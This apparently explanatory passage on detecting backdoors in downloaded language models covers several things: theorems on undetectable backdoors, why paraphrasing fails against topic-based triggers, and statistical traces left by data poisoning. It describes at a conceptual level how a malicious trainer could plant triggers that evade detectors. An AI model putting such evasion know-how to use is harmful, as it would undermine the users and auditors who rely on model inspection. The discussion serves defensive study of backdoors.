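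The method replaces the user's question with random questions whose answers reveal the answer the user wants. Nobody knows how to do this for a request such as "write a login page for this website". Paraphrasing the prompt only produces questions close to the original, and a malicious trainer can corrupt all the inputs near a given one with no noticeable effect on overall accuracy. Paraphrasing might break up a trigger phrase, but it would not remove a trigger based on topic, such as "any request about the Linux kernel".

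### From the theorems to a downloaded model

If the assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can have both high recall and a low false positive rate on every kind of model. Buyers should therefore be sceptical of anyone who claims to detect all backdoors, however good the test results. This conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that inspecting a downloaded language model is pointless.

In these constructions, the attacker either controls random numbers that training never changes or releases the model through an obfuscator. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model on poisoned examples does neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors from data poisoning would not be undetectable in their sense, because existing methods can find statistical traces of them. The traces that Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues found in fine-tuned weights support this, at least for small models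 and attackers who don't try to hide.

Ordinary language models also don't meet the conditions of the theorems. A transformer, the usual design, begins by looking up a learned vector for each token, whereas Bogdanov and colleagues require a first layer of fixed random numbers. Their severe restrictions on later layers cause problems even for ordinary image classifiers, so their demonstration only represents pictures as lists of numbers. If an attacker replaced a model's first layer, a company with a trusted original could easily detect the change by comparing the two models.

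The gap between theory and practice may be closing for other models. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two constructions from 2026 for more realistic image classifiers. One comes with a result on computational undetectability for already-trained models, and the other with experiments in which the backdoor withstood several defences.

The lack of a theorem about transformers is not evidence that their backdoors are visible, and nobody has proved that they are. An attacker only needs a backdoor that defeats the detectors their victims use, not every efficient detector.
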